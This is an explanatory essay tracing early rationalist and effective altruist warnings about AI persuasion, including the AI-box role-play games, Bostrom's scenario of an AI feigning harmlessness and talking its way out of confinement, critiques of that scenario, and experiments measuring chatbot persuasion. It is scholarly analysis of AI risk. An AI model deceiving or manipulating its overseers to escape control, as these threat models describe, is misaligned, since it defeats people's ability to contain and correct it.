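# Early Warnings About AI Persuasion from Rationalists and Effective Altruists, and How Outsiders Received Them

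## Persuasion, manipulation and the communities that worried about them

AI persuasion is the use of artificial intelligence to change people's beliefs or behavior through communication. Examples include a chatbot that argues for a candidate and software that writes thousands of fundraising appeals and keeps the ones that bring in money. Since the early 2000s, members of the overlapping rationalist and effective altruist movements have argued that it could do great damage. Some feared that a very capable machine would gain power by persuading people. Others expected people to use persuasive software on one another until public debate stopped working. For most of that time no such system existed, and the warnings rested on argument, analogy and a much-discussed role-play called the AI-box experiment, in which a person playing a confined AI tries to persuade someone else to release it.

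Such systems now exist. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* that AI systems moved people's stated opinions further than champion debaters did. Whether this supports the early warnings depends a good deal on the definition of persuasion, which often differed between the people who gave the warnings and those who ran the experiments.

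### Persuasion and manipulation

In *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, the cognitive scientists Jones and Bergen (2024) define the main terms as nested categories. Influence is the broadest and covers any way of changing a person's beliefs or behaviour. Persuasion is influence that appeals to the person's own thinking and that the person could in principle resist, which excludes coercion. It can be rational, openly using evidence and argument, or manipulative, covertly exploiting weak points in how people decide. Deception is manipulation that plants a false belief.

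Some writers use "persuasion" only for rational persuasion. AI researchers mostly use it more broadly, to mean changing what someone believes or does through communication. They do so partly because a person or a model told to change someone's mind will probably mix fair arguments with unfair ones, and an experimenter who records only the change of mind cannot separate the two. Manipulation means influence that works by deceiving people or bypassing their reasoning.

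Philosophers dispute that second definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) sorts most of the rival accounts into those that treat manipulation as bypassing reason, as trickery or as pressure, and each has trouble with ordinary cases. Requiring manipulation to be hidden excludes nagging and guilt trips, since the target usually knows what is going on. Counting every non-rational influence as manipulation would include a graphic poster about the dangers of smoking. *An Elusive Concept* (2025), the opening chapter of a book on the subject, raises the suspicion that no definition will ever capture manipulation.

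Suppose a town is about to vote on a tram line, and an opponent tells residents that injuries on a neighbouring city's trams rose by half last year. The figure is correct, but injuries went from two to three while the number of passengers doubled, so the risk per journey fell by a quarter. A resident who concludes that trams are becoming more dangerous now holds a false belief, as the opponent intended. The remark has the form of rational persuasion, because it offers a checkable fact as evidence, but it has the effect of deception. A fact-checker who went through the conversation sentence by sentence would pass it. Jones and Bergen say there may be no bright line when facts are used selectively, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the same doubt about nutrition labels, which may steer shoppers towards health and away from taste merely through the choice of what to print.

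Ordinary definitions of lying and deceiving refer to what the speaker believes and intends, which makes them hard to apply to a language model, a program trained to predict text. Researchers disagree about whether such a program has beliefs or intentions at all. One way to avoid this question is to define deception by behaviour alone. Jones and Bergen use the term "strategic deception" only when a system can give true answers but selectively gives false ones when its instructions or rewards favour them. This definition excludes models that are simply mistaken.

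### Two meanings of superhuman persuasion

"Superhuman persuasion", in its plainest sense, means persuading better than the best human persuaders. Like "superhuman" in chess, it is a ranking and doesn't measure the size of the effect. If the best human moves listeners by four points on some scale and a machine moves them by six, the machine is superhuman, though most of its listeners may remain unconvinced. Other writers use the term for a much stronger, nearly irresistible influence that would let a machine talk almost anyone into doing almost anything.

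The forum post *Levels of superpersuasion* describes the levels between the two. Its scale runs from subhuman persuasion through the ordinary salesman, the charismatic leader and "hypnotic" influence to arbitrary control of a person's behaviour. The post considers it unlikely that AI will go beyond matching history's most persuasive leaders while tailoring its appeal to great numbers of people at once. It argues that intelligence cannot make up for every handicap. A superhuman chess program with half its pieces missing loses to a mediocre player, and a machine with only a few hundred words to work with may be in the same position.

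*Slightly super persuasion will do*, a post on the rationalist forum LessWrong, argues that the stronger meaning is irrelevant. It says that Lenin and Bonaparte took over states without being irresistible speakers, and that an AI could back many ambitious people and put its effort behind whichever of them made progress. The strength of this argument depends on why such leaders succeeded. *Levels of superpersuasion* attributes such success mostly to circumstance. Rasputin, for instance, found a frightened royal family with a sick child. *Slightly super persuasion will do* grants that luck played a part but replies that an AI can wait for an opportunity or help to create one. Both posts rely on no more than a handful of historical anecdotes.

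Even the weaker meaning requires choosing a human opponent. *My brush with superhuman persuasion*, also on LessWrong, dismisses victories over "bored undergrads in a chat window" as no evidence of superhuman ability. Hackenburg and colleagues addressed this kind of objection by recruiting 56 debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, including four world champions. Debaters of that level set a demanding standard for typed argument about public policy, but they are less obviously the right comparison for selling cars or founding a sect.

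Some people in these debates count bribery and blackmail as superhuman persuasion, while others mean only talk, and two people can argue for a long time before noticing that they are using different definitions. *My brush with superhuman persuasion* describes a market its writer opened on Manifold, a play-money prediction site. The writer promised to try very hard to settle it as "no" and invited users to change that decision. Users threatened bad ratings, offered cat pictures and pledged about $4,000 to charity, and the writer eventually gave in. If an AI had supplied the money, it would be unclear whether the AI's persuasive ability or the money itself had changed the decision.

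### Earlier worries about persuasive machines

People feared machines that could influence the mind before either community existed. In a 1960 essay quoted in Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety*, Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, wrote that machines operating at "a higher and higher psychological level" brought the catastrophe of machine dominance nearer. He was writing more about control than persuasion. The first well-known case of people being swayed by conversation with a machine came a few years later.

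In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published ELIZA, a program that held typed conversations. Its best-known script imitated a psychotherapist. Without understanding what the user had typed, the program looked for keywords and rearranged the user's sentence into a question or a prompt. A remark about the user's mother might bring a request to hear more about the family. Weizenbaum's secretary, who had watched him work on the program for months, asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private, and some psychiatrists saw in it the beginnings of automated therapy. Weizenbaum was appalled at how readily people credited the program with understanding. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) he wrote that short exposure to a simple program could produce powerful delusions in normal people, and he argued that computers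 ought not to perform certain tasks, such as a therapist's or a judge's, whether or not they could. His evidence was anecdotal, and ELIZA was not designed to change anyone's mind, but people who credit a program with understanding are more likely to take its advice.

B. J. Fogg, a psychologist at Stanford University, studied how to make computers persuasive on purpose. He founded a laboratory for what he called persuasive technology in the late 1990s, and his 2003 book of that name defined persuasion as "the attempt to change attitudes or behaviors or both" (quoted in UXmatters' *Persuasion and Manipulation*, 2008). The definition does not require argument, so a step counter or a well-timed reminder can qualify. Fogg also listed the advantages that a computer has over a human persuader: it can repeat a request indefinitely, remain anonymous, handle far more data, and reach millions of people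 as easily as one. He treated these as design opportunities that called for an ethical code, which he gave designers, and did not predict a catastrophe. Much of his list returned years later in warnings about AI.

### The rationalists and the effective altruists

Writers who did predict catastrophe gathered mostly online. The rationalist community is a loose network of people who want to reason better, many of whom regard advanced AI as a threat to human survival. From the early 2000s, Eliezer Yudkowsky ran SL4, a mailing list about radical future technology where early members of the community met. The blog Overcoming Bias followed in 2006, and in 2009 Yudkowsky founded LessWrong, which became the community's main forum. Scott Alexander's blog Slate Star Codex brought in a wider readership from 2013.

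Two organizations grew alongside the blogs. In 2000, Yudkowsky helped found the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, to work on making AI systems pursue what their designers or users intend, a problem the field came to call alignment. The Center for Applied Rationality has taught reasoning techniques in workshops since 2012. Technology investors, including Peter Thiel and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, provided funding.

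Effective altruism (EA) began with charity, and its adherents use evidence and argument to decide how to do the most good. The philosophers Peter Singer, Toby Ord and William MacAskill shaped its thinking before and after it took its name in 2011. The Centre for Effective Altruism organises the movement, 80,000 Hours advises people on careers, and the EA Forum is the movement's counterpart to LessWrong. EA's largest funder has been Open Philanthropy, renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025, which spends the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna. The Future Fund of Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange FTX also gave heavily for part of 2022, until FTX went bankrupt.

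Rationalists need not donate to charity, and effective altruists may focus on malaria or factory farming and never think about AI. The two groups overlap in their concern with existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues, several of them at Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, studied that overlap as outsiders. Their paper, *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, describes communities that merged into one "epistemic community" with shared values and its own ways of producing knowledge: web forums, career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. The merger may since have gone further than the founders of effective altruism would like. According to *The soul of EA is in trouble*, many people who once called themselves effective altruists now say only that they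 work on AI safety.

These habits affected how the warnings spread. A blog post could set out an odd idea within days, without peer review, and draw hundreds of comments. It could also go unread by everyone who knew the relevant research. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* argues that by building their own intellectual world, researchers worried about existential risk escaped academia's drawbacks but perhaps also lost some of its strengths.

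Four outside audiences had reason to care whether the warnings were right. Machine-learning researchers knew what the systems could do and had their own views on how the technology would develop. Scholars of misinformation and political psychology had spent decades measuring how little most campaigns change people's minds. AI ethicists concentrated on documented harms from systems already in use, and commentators often cast them as opponents of AI safety advocates. Policymakers had to decide whether any of this called for a law.

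### How researchers measure persuasion

The political psychologists brought randomized experiments with them. Researchers randomly assign participants to a treatment group, which receives the persuasive message or conversation, or a control group, which does not. With enough people, the groups will be alike on average in age, politics, stubbornness and everything else, so a clear difference afterwards must come from the treatment. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues asked people in Britain to rate their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, before and after a conversation with a language model. The effect was the average final rating in the treatment group minus the average in the control group. In the contest with debaters, the control group chatted with an AI about something non-political, which rules out the possibility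 that simply talking to a chatbot shifted the ratings.

Suppose that after such an experiment the control group averages 50 and the treated group 55. The effect is 5 percentage points. To compare it with a study that used a different scale, researchers divide by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual answers spread around the average. If that is 25 points, the effect is

(55 − 50) / 25 = 0.2 standard deviations.

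In a population with less varied opinions and a standard deviation of 10, the same five points would be 0.5 standard deviations. The precision of the estimate depends on sample size. With 500 people in each group and a standard deviation of 25, the margin of error is about three points either way, so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from two to eight points. The result also depends on the comparison group. If a human persuader had brought a third group to 53, the machine's lead over the human would be two points, although its effect relative to the control group would still be five.

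"Percentage points" is a slightly misleading unit here, because the points are positions on a scale, not shares of people. An average shift of five points could mean that everyone moved by five or that one person in ten moved by fifty, and it does not tell us how many people changed sides. If everyone moved by five, and people vote for a measure whenever their agreement is above 50, only people who started just below 50 would change their votes, while someone who went from 20 to 25 would still be opposed.

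People also don't reliably act on the opinions they report. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, measured both participants' support for real petitions and whether they signed them. Across fifteen combinations of AI model and conversation type, the effect on support was almost uncorrelated with the effect on signing (a correlation of 0.05). A moderate relationship could go undetected with only fifteen combinations, but a second experiment with eight persuasion strategies found no significant link either. Opinions moved mainly among people who had not supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already did, so measuring only attitudes may miss a chatbot's ability to persuade existing supporters to act.

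A survey answer also differs from a vote because persuasion can fade before an election and voters may not pay attention to the message. In one experiment by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, between 36 and 42 per cent of the original effect remained a month later. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, stress that a voter has to receive a message before accepting it. Experimenters can pay people to sit through a political conversation, but a campaign has to find another way to get them to start one, and its rivals will be talking to the same people. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* estimates that political advertising realistically changes vote choice by less than one percentage point and suggests that AI persuasion operates on a different scale. Part of that contrast comes from the units, since the advertising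 figure counts votes and most of the chatbot figures record where people place themselves between 0 and 100.

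## The claim that a superintelligence could talk people into anything, 2002 to 2016

The early warnings about persuasion began as a response to a proposal to run a powerful AI on a computer with no network connection and no machinery to control. Its makers would exchange typed messages with it, study its answers, and release it only when they felt sure it was safe.

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his writing on nanotechnology, had already argued that rules or physical confinement would let people safely use a superhuman machine's results. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, called confinement "intrinsically impractical" in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). He asked readers to imagine being locked in a house, with little access to the outside, by masters who think a million times more slowly. At that ratio, each minute the masters spend on a decision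 gives the prisoner nearly two years to prepare for it. Vinge thought the prisoner would surely come up with "helpful advice" in that time that would also set him free.

This prisoner is only a human mind running fast, which Vinge called weak superhumanity. He expected a better kind of mind to differ from ours far more profoundly, just as a thousand years of a dog's thinking would probably never add up to a human insight. He also doubted that rules built into the machine would help, because rules strict enough to be safe would make it less capable than unrestricted rivals, and competition would favour the rivals.

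Vinge's prisoner escapes by making a useful suggestion, which the masters follow without realizing it will free the prisoner. In Yudkowsky's later version, the prisoner escapes by persuading its captors to let it out.

### "Humans are not secure"

Yudkowsky set out his case in a short imaginary dialogue. One speaker proposes the sealed box, with a single channel to the original programmers. The other answers that it might hold a machine less clever than people, but that a "transhuman" AI, one well beyond human ability, would convince its keepers to let it out. As premises and a conclusion, the reply runs roughly as follows:

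1. The machine wants to get out, and it thinks both faster and better than a human being.
2. It can exchange text with at least one person who has the power to release it.
3. Some series of messages would make that person want to release it. ("Humans are not secure.")
4. A mind that thinks faster and better than ours can probably find those messages.
5. Therefore the machine will probably get out, however good the locks are.

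The third premise comes from computer security. A program is insecure if some input can make it do something its owner never authorised, even if the owner can't think of that input. Yudkowsky thought the same was true of people. The defender of the box says that he can always refuse and can't imagine anything that would change his mind, but Yudkowsky thought this showed only that the defender had not yet thought of the right words.

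The box plan makes this premise easier to accept. Its supporters meant to let the machine out once it had convinced them that it was friendly, so the gatekeeper had to be open to being convinced. An unfriendly machine would have to persuade him that it was friendly, which he was already waiting to hear.

The fourth premise is more doubtful. A boxed machine has no copy of its gatekeeper to practise on, whereas an intruder with a stolen copy of a program can try a million inputs without the owner noticing. The gatekeeper answers at typing speed and may become suspicious after one clumsy attempt. Thinking faster gives the machine more time to plan each message but no more evidence about the person reading it, so the machine would need to have learned a good deal about people beforehand. Colin Hales, a subscriber to the mailing list where Yudkowsky publicised his case, objected that an AI able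 to understand its jailer that well would never have been in the box. Yudkowsky mostly agreed, but he expected people to keep proposing bigger boxes, such as a sealed laboratory, or boxing a machine only after it had learned about the world.

### The AI-box experiment

Yudkowsky offered to test the claim on people who denied it. He would play the AI and the doubter would play the gatekeeper, and they would talk in a private chat channel for at least two hours. The gatekeeper could resolve in advance, however firmly, to keep the AI in its box, and Yudkowsky would pay him a small sum if he did. In *AI-Box Experiments*, Yudkowsky (2002) told the Extropians, a mailing list for enthusiasts of radical future technology, on 6 July 2002 that he had run the test twice. Both gatekeepers let him out, Nathan Russell in March with $10 at stake and David McFadzean in July with $20.

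*AI in a box* (Arepo, 2011), a utilitarian forum post by someone who usually had a low opinion of Yudkowsky, reports that Russell, the first gatekeeper, thought it unlikely that he would release the AI, and that McFadzean, the second, did not think it possible. McFadzean also knew that Russell had given in.

The players had agreed beforehand only on secrecy and the two-hour minimum. Yudkowsky wrote a full protocol after the second game, and said he had voluntarily followed the AI player's rules in both games. Under this protocol, the AI player may promise anything within the story but may not offer real money or make real threats. The gatekeeper must release the AI knowingly and willingly. It does not count if the AI player tricks him into typing the words, or gets him to accept a blueprint or a restricted internet connection that a real AI could use to escape. The gatekeeper has to keep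 talking, but he may be illogical, drop out of character or simply refuse to release the AI. He also settles any dispute about the rules.

The AI player therefore has a harder task than Vinge's prisoner, who could escape by giving a single piece of bad advice. Other rules favour the AI player. The gatekeeper has sole authority over the box and may not consult his friends. He must also accept the AI player's account of any simulated test, so if he demands a cure for cancer, the AI player can say that the AI has provided one.

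The players may reveal only the outcome unless both agree to reveal more. When a subscriber asked to see the conversations, Yudkowsky refused. He explained that readers would say they wouldn't have been convinced by *that*, and would go on believing they were safe. He added, apparently as a joke, that he didn't want anyone else to know "the human root password".

The list was divided. Michael Wiik called the protocol ridiculous and asked what it could prove if the person playing the AI was free to lie. Yudkowsky replied that the gatekeeper himself had to announce the release, so the AI player could not cheat without his consent. He said the aim was to refute people who took their inability to imagine being convinced as proof that it couldn't happen. Hal Finney (2002), in *Re: AI-Box Experiments*, was impressed, but wondered how committed the gatekeepers had been, what they imagined would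 happen if they opened the box, and why they wanted to keep it shut. He suggested that other people question each gatekeeper in public beforehand, so that everyone could see how firm he was. Yudkowsky promised to propose this the next time he set up a game.

Yudkowsky played three more games after people began offering him thousands of dollars if he could talk his way out. He accepted only after checking that they could afford to lose the money. He thought they were more curious than sincerely convinced that no AI could persuade them. He won the first of these games and lost the next two, then stopped because he disliked the person he became when he started to lose. Over all five games, three gatekeepers released him and two refused.

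### What five secret games can show

Yudkowsky described the first results as "strictly anecdotal evidence". If the reports are true, confident people did give in, including a man who had said that he could not imagine anything that would persuade him. Even one such case would show that people who can't imagine being convinced can still be convinced.

The games cannot establish how often people would give in. Gatekeepers released the AI in three of the five games, or 60 per cent, but even if they had been a random sample of the public, the 95 per cent confidence interval would run from about 15 to about 95 per cent. In fact they were volunteers from circles already interested in superintelligence, and Yudkowsky's stated policy in 2002 was to play only against people who favoured boxing an AI and could not imagine being persuaded. His page on the experiment also lists only the first two games,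 both of which he won, so a reader who knows only that page will think he never lost, although he disclosed the defeats elsewhere.

Because of the secrecy, outsiders can't tell what moved the gatekeepers either. It might have been a good argument, sympathy, tiredness, or a wish to help a cause they shared. Byzantine Laser's *The AI Box Experiment* started a discussion on the forum of the role-playing game Eclipse Phase, where one participant, a scientist, asked why anyone should believe the games had taken place at all. Another participant, who knew some of the players, vouched for their sincerity but wanted someone to repeat the experiment properly and publish it with transcripts.

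No machine took part in the games, so applying them to AI requires the inference that if a clever man can do this in an evening, a far cleverer machine could do it more dependably. The inference has some force, since a real gatekeeper might have to hold out for years. But he would also believe that a mistake could be catastrophic, while Russell stood to lose ten dollars. When gatekeepers had thousands of dollars at stake, two out of three refused to release the "AI". Three games can't show that the money made the difference, especially as the players differed in other ways, but they give some weight to Finney's question about motive.

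Other people's attempts have not settled the matter. LessWrong's *AI Boxing* records that Justin Corwin played the AI in 26 games with no time limit, against gatekeepers he had approached himself, and that, like Yudkowsky, he won often but not always. Approaching the gatekeepers avoids one kind of self-selection, but it doesn't make them a random sample. Tuxedage, in *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*, reported one victory as the AI, after a defeat in January 2013. Two more defeats followed that September. Tuxedage thought that gatekeepers ought to win by default and that victories for the AI were "definitely the exception rather than the norm". The gatekeeper who had lost to Tuxedage later described the episode as a phase and decided that opening the box had been a mistake, though in a real case the AI would already have been released.

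Some later players found the game dull. In *I played as AI in AI box and it was generally frustrating*, the AI player lost to a gatekeeper who found it uninteresting. A commenter there said that in real life he would answer a plausible argument by sleeping on it and asking other clever people, which the game forbids.

A real laboratory could make such consultation compulsory. Participants in the Eclipse Phase discussion pointed out that prisoners constantly argue for their release but rarely get out that way, because guards work within a system of checks and penalties. Psychologists can talk to prisoners without having the power to release them. Byzantine Laser suspected that gatekeepers would fail much less often if there were three of them, and Yudkowsky suggested committees of gatekeepers as a variant for others to try. Suppose a persuader has a one-in-ten chance of convincing any given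 person, and each person decides independently. If three people must all agree to open the box, the chance falls to one in a thousand. If any one of twenty people can open it alone, the chance rises to 88 per cent. Real colleagues influence one another, so neither figure is a forecast, but the rules for who can open the box may matter as much as the persuader's skill.

Academic work on confinement took a more moderate position. In *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford, considered machines that only answer questions. He agreed that their users would still be vulnerable to traps and social engineering, and might come to depend on the machine, but he judged such a system strictly safer than an unconfined one and proposed further precautions. If confinement is one of several precautions, a persuasive machine weakens the plan but does not make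 it worthless.

### Bostrom's social manipulation superpower

The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom brought the idea to a much wider audience in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015) credited him with bringing order to ideas that might never have survived outside a "half-crazy Internet ecosystem". In *Taking Superintelligence Seriously*, Brundage noted that Bill Gates and Elon Musk had enthusiastically recommended the book, and complained that people often misdescribed Bostrom's arguments.

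The sixth chapter of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* is about the skills a machine would need to take control of the world. *Superintelligence 8*, a set of notes for an online reading group, lists his six "superpowers": amplifying its own intelligence, strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and making money. Social manipulation would help the machine escape human control, win support, and get people to do what it wanted. Persuasion was important to the scenario because a program with no body and no legal standing would need people to act for it, at least at first.

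Bostrom derived this ability from general intelligence. In his scenario, programmers build a system that gets better and better at improving itself. Eventually it does most of the work, and its intelligence grows explosively. As it grows, it may acquire whichever superpowers it still lacks, since a system that is excellent at AI research can design better social skills for itself. It then makes a long-term plan, pretends to be harmless and, if necessary, talks or hacks its way out of confinement before acting openly. Bostrom treats persuasion as one more intellectual skill that a sufficiently good designer of minds could build, and no step in the scenario depends on findings about how people change their minds.

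Bostrom called an ability "super" only if it substantially exceeded the combined capabilities of the rest of civilisation, a much higher bar than beating the best human persuader. But the term compares abilities, so it doesn't imply that nobody could resist being persuaded.

Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, criticized the inference from intelligence to power in *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence* (2014). He objected that in Bostrom's scenarios a superintelligence seemed able to do almost anything, including manipulate people psychologically. Bostrom had compared the gap between a superintelligence and a human to that between a human and a mouse. Davis asked what would follow if it were more like the gap between an elephant and a mouse, since elephants have far bigger brains than mice but do not run the world. He also argued that a machine ten times as fast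 as another can do nothing the slower one couldn't do in ten times the time.

Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute replied the following year. *Davis on AI capability and motivation* said that Bostrom had never claimed omnipotence, and that a machine would need only the kind of advantage that people have over chimpanzees. It also argued that saving time was the danger, since a mind a million times faster than ours could do more than a century's thinking in an hour. That answer is strong for scientific theory or code but weaker for persuasion, because a machine that could do a century's thinking before sending a message would still have to wait for the person to reply.

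MIRI also listed questions that Bostrom's case depends on. One that is central to the claim about persuasion is whether a machine's other abilities would keep up if its programming ability improved in a cascade, or lag far behind. A footnote gives physics and psychology as examples. The reply did not answer the question for psychology, but it said that a self-improving machine would probably give priority to skills that serve many different goals, electrical engineering before impressionist painting. By that reasoning, the machine would certainly try to acquire social skill. In 2015 it was an open question whether it could do so by thought alone, without long practice on people.

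Davis's second objection concerned manipulation directly. He argued that a master manipulator must understand what people consider moral, because anyone who seems completely amoral is at a great disadvantage in dealing with them. Davis saw no technical obstacle to making a machine that understood human morality also follow it. He suggested telling it to do nothing that a chosen group of admirable dead people would have seriously disapproved of. He specified dead people because Bostrom would predict that the machine would manipulate the preferences of living ones. MIRI found the idea interesting but answered that understanding someone's motives does not mean sharing them. Davis was right that manipulation requires moral knowledge, but a manipulator can use that knowledge merely to appear decent, as confidence tricksters do.

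### Stephen Hawking's cat

In October 2016 Maciej Cegłowski, a web developer and essayist, gave a talk in Zagreb that became one of the best-known attacks on Bostrom's book. He published the text on Idle Words as *Superintelligence* (2016). In his summary of the case for alarm, a machine improves itself until it understands our emotions and intellect well enough to talk us into giving it access to factories, custom-made DNA or the internet. Cegłowski doubted that understanding us would give it that much power.

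Cegłowski argued that if the gap between two minds is large enough, the cleverer one may be no better at thinking like the other than we are at thinking like a cat. He asked his audience to picture Stephen Hawking trying to get a cat into a carrier. Hawking was one of the cleverest people alive and could think at length about what cats want, but if the cat didn't want to go in, there was nothing he could do. Cegłowski anticipated the complaint that he was exploiting Hawking's disability, and replied that a new AI would also lack a body. It would sit on a server and have to talk people into things. In another version he replaced Hawking with Einstein, whom he jokingly made burly, and who fared little better in a contest that no longer had anything to do with intelligence. His third example was Australia's attempt in the 1930s to cull its emus with soldiers and machine guns, which he said the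 emus won.

The analogy is flawed because cats don't have language. Hawking could not promise his cat a reward, lie to it, or tell it that others had already agreed. People use these methods on one another every day, and they work often enough to support whole professions. Owners can get even cats into carriers by leaving the carrier open for a week with food inside, though that takes hands and a supply of food.

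This objection weakens Cegłowski's cat example more than his point about modelling other minds, since sharing a language with people doesn't guarantee a deep understanding of them. But persuasion may not require such understanding. People confided in ELIZA, which had no model of them, and the AI systems that have since out-persuaded champion debaters may not think like humans either.

A commenter on Tuxedage's games gave sceptics a better comparison, a two-year-old who hates you and won't eat vegetables. The child has some language and is much less intelligent than the adult, but can still hold out through stubbornness. Adults can be stubborn too, and they can also walk away, ask a friend, or notice that a stranger who wants the keys is suspiciously charming. The machine can use language to reach people, but people can also use it to compare notes and warn one another.

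The best answer on Yudkowsky's side is that the examples of the cat and the child make the task too hard by fixing the target. Hawking had to move a particular cat that night. A machine in contact with many people could look for whoever was easiest to convince, or ask for something smaller and more reasonable than its freedom. This answer works well against Cegłowski, but it gives up part of Yudkowsky's original claim that a transhuman mind could probably take over a human mind through a text terminal, including the mind of a gatekeeper who was on his guard. Finding one persuadable person among thousands takes less power, and it is much easier to believe that a machine could do it.

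### An idea too persuasive to trust

Cegłowski also asked whether the case for AI risk was itself a piece of dangerous persuasion. He called many believers in superintelligence "freakishly smart" and said they could out-argue anyone, but he did not think this made them right. He described himself as incredibly persuadable. He used to drive home through Vermont at night listening to a radio show about the paranormal, and would pull over under a streetlight, convinced that a UFO was about to take him. Stories about AI gave him the same feeling. He wondered whether superintelligence was just a "memetic hazard", an idea that does harm by spreading.

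Cegłowski cited the rationalist Scott Alexander, who as a young man had read a series of alternative histories by cranks. Alexander found each one convincing until he read the rebuttal, which convinced him too. Because the histories contradicted each other, he concluded that his sense of being convinced was unreliable in that field. He called the resulting caution "epistemic learned helplessness". Cegłowski made a similar distinction between an inside view, which weighs an argument on its merits, and an outside view, which considers who is making it and what usually comes of believing such people. If visitors in robes and beads offer an irrefutable proof that a UFO is coming, he argued, it is sensible to remain wary of the proof and take into account that they live in a remote compound.

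The outside view is a good rule for deciding what to do with one's life, but it is a weak test of truth because some strange arguments are correct and it can't identify them. Cegłowski's opening example illustrates the problem. Before the first atomic bomb test, physicists asked whether the explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. Cegłowski called this a legitimate concern, and the physicists settled it by calculation, which is the inside view. He treated AI differently because the laws of nuclear reactions were fairly well understood in 1945, while nobody had a comparable theory of minds. The lack of such a theory is a fair reason to distrust confident predictions of doom, and an equally good reason to distrust confident reassurance.

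The two halves of the talk also conflict. If clever people can argue others into reorganising their lives around a mistake, using only essays and conversation, then people are easier to persuade than the story of the cat implies. The remedy Cegłowski recommended is close to the gatekeeper's best defence, which is to decline to act on an argument even when you can't find the flaw in it. The AI-box protocol allowed Russell and McFadzean to do this by typing "no" for two hours, but they did not.

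A gatekeeper who dismisses every argument he can't refute also has to dismiss the machine's good advice, and nobody would build a boxed AI merely to ignore it. Refusal works best against a plain request to open the door, and less well against Vinge's prisoner, who never makes one.

### What machine-learning researchers thought

Most people who built learning systems in these years regarded such scenarios as a distraction. In *Transcript: Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Ariel Conn (2016), who worked for the Future of Life Institute, a group concerned with such risks, recalled watching all four of the White House's AI symposia that summer. Researchers there repeatedly insisted on discussing only short-term issues and did not want to think about superintelligence. Andrew Ng, then at the Chinese technology company Baidu, had compared worrying about long-term AI to worrying about overpopulation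 on Mars. Conn noticed that the symposium researchers kept bringing up control and transparency when they described their own work.

Some of them thought superintelligence was possible. In a survey that Vincent Müller and Bostrom published in 2016, the typical expert thought human-level machine intelligence more likely than not by 2050. But predicting when human-level AI will arrive doesn't settle whether it could persuade people to let it out of a laboratory, and the systems of 2016 were too limited to give people much reason to ask. Dario Amodei, who had just moved from Google to OpenAI, told Conn's listeners about speech recognisers that performed superbly on unaccented American voices in a quiet room and terribly on accented speech or noisy recordings.

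A few researchers engaged with Bostrom's reasoning in detail. Neil Lawrence argued in *Machine learning futures 6* (2016) that people can think far more than they can say, whereas computers can share their results about as fast as they produce them. On this view, much of human intelligence comes from coping with that limit, since we have to guess what others mean and feel when they can tell us so little. If emotional intelligence arises this way, a machine without the same limit might be unable to reproduce it, and so might never surpass people in every respect. This objection was more precise than the one about the cat because it gave a reason why social skill in particular might not develop alongside other abilities, but it too was conjecture. Even if Lawrence was right about the origins of human emotional intelligence, a machine might learn to persuade in some other way.

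Amodei took a middle position. He found Bostrom and Yudkowsky thought-provoking, but for the time being he wanted to keep his research to the kinds of systems that already existed, and he expected this to leave the field better equipped if the stranger scenarios ever arose. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which he had just written with colleagues at Google and elsewhere, dealt with five problems: harmful side effects, systems that cheat on their stated goals, goals that are impractical for people to check, dangerous trial and error, and failure in unfamiliar conditions. None of the five was about persuasion, and when Amodei explained them to Conn, his usual example was a cleaning robot.

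## Threat models that do not need superintelligence, 2018 to 2021

One problem on Amodei's list was that learning systems can fail in unfamiliar conditions. In 2018 Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for an early proposal for digital money, argued on LessWrong that people have the same weakness and that AI would expose it. Yudkowsky and Bostrom had imagined a machine that persuades people in order to get something from them. Dai thought that a machine whose only goal was to help could also do serious damage, as could people who used persuasive machines on one another.

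Dai still had very capable machines in mind, but his argument didn't depend on them. Over the next three years, Daniel Kokotajlo and Beth Barnes described ways that much weaker software, some of it already on sale, might have similar effects.

### Values that work only in familiar conditions

To make an image classifier, engineers show a program labelled photographs until it can label new ones correctly. The program is reliable on pictures like those it has seen, but if it learned from streets in daylight, it may misread the same streets at night, a problem researchers call distributional shift. Someone who can test it repeatedly may also find an adversarial example, an input designed to fool it. In one case, researchers altered a photograph of a panda so slightly that people could see no difference, and the program labelled it a gibbon.

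Dai saw no reason why human values should be exempt from the kind of failures seen in classifiers. He had once thought of human errors as like software bugs, which turn up in rare cases. The comparison with classifiers convinced him that people "probably only behave sensibly in a small, hard to define region" of possible situations and behave badly outside it.

An AI that sincerely tried to help could push people out of that region. It might give them power faster than their moral development could keep up. It might offer pleasures that part of the mind can't refuse, like stronger versions of today's games and social media. If they asked for moral guidance, it might give them arguments that were wrong but extremely persuasive. Dai acknowledged that new technology would cause some of these problems without AI, but he expected AI to make them worse by speeding up invention more than it sped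 up our understanding of how to handle inventions safely.

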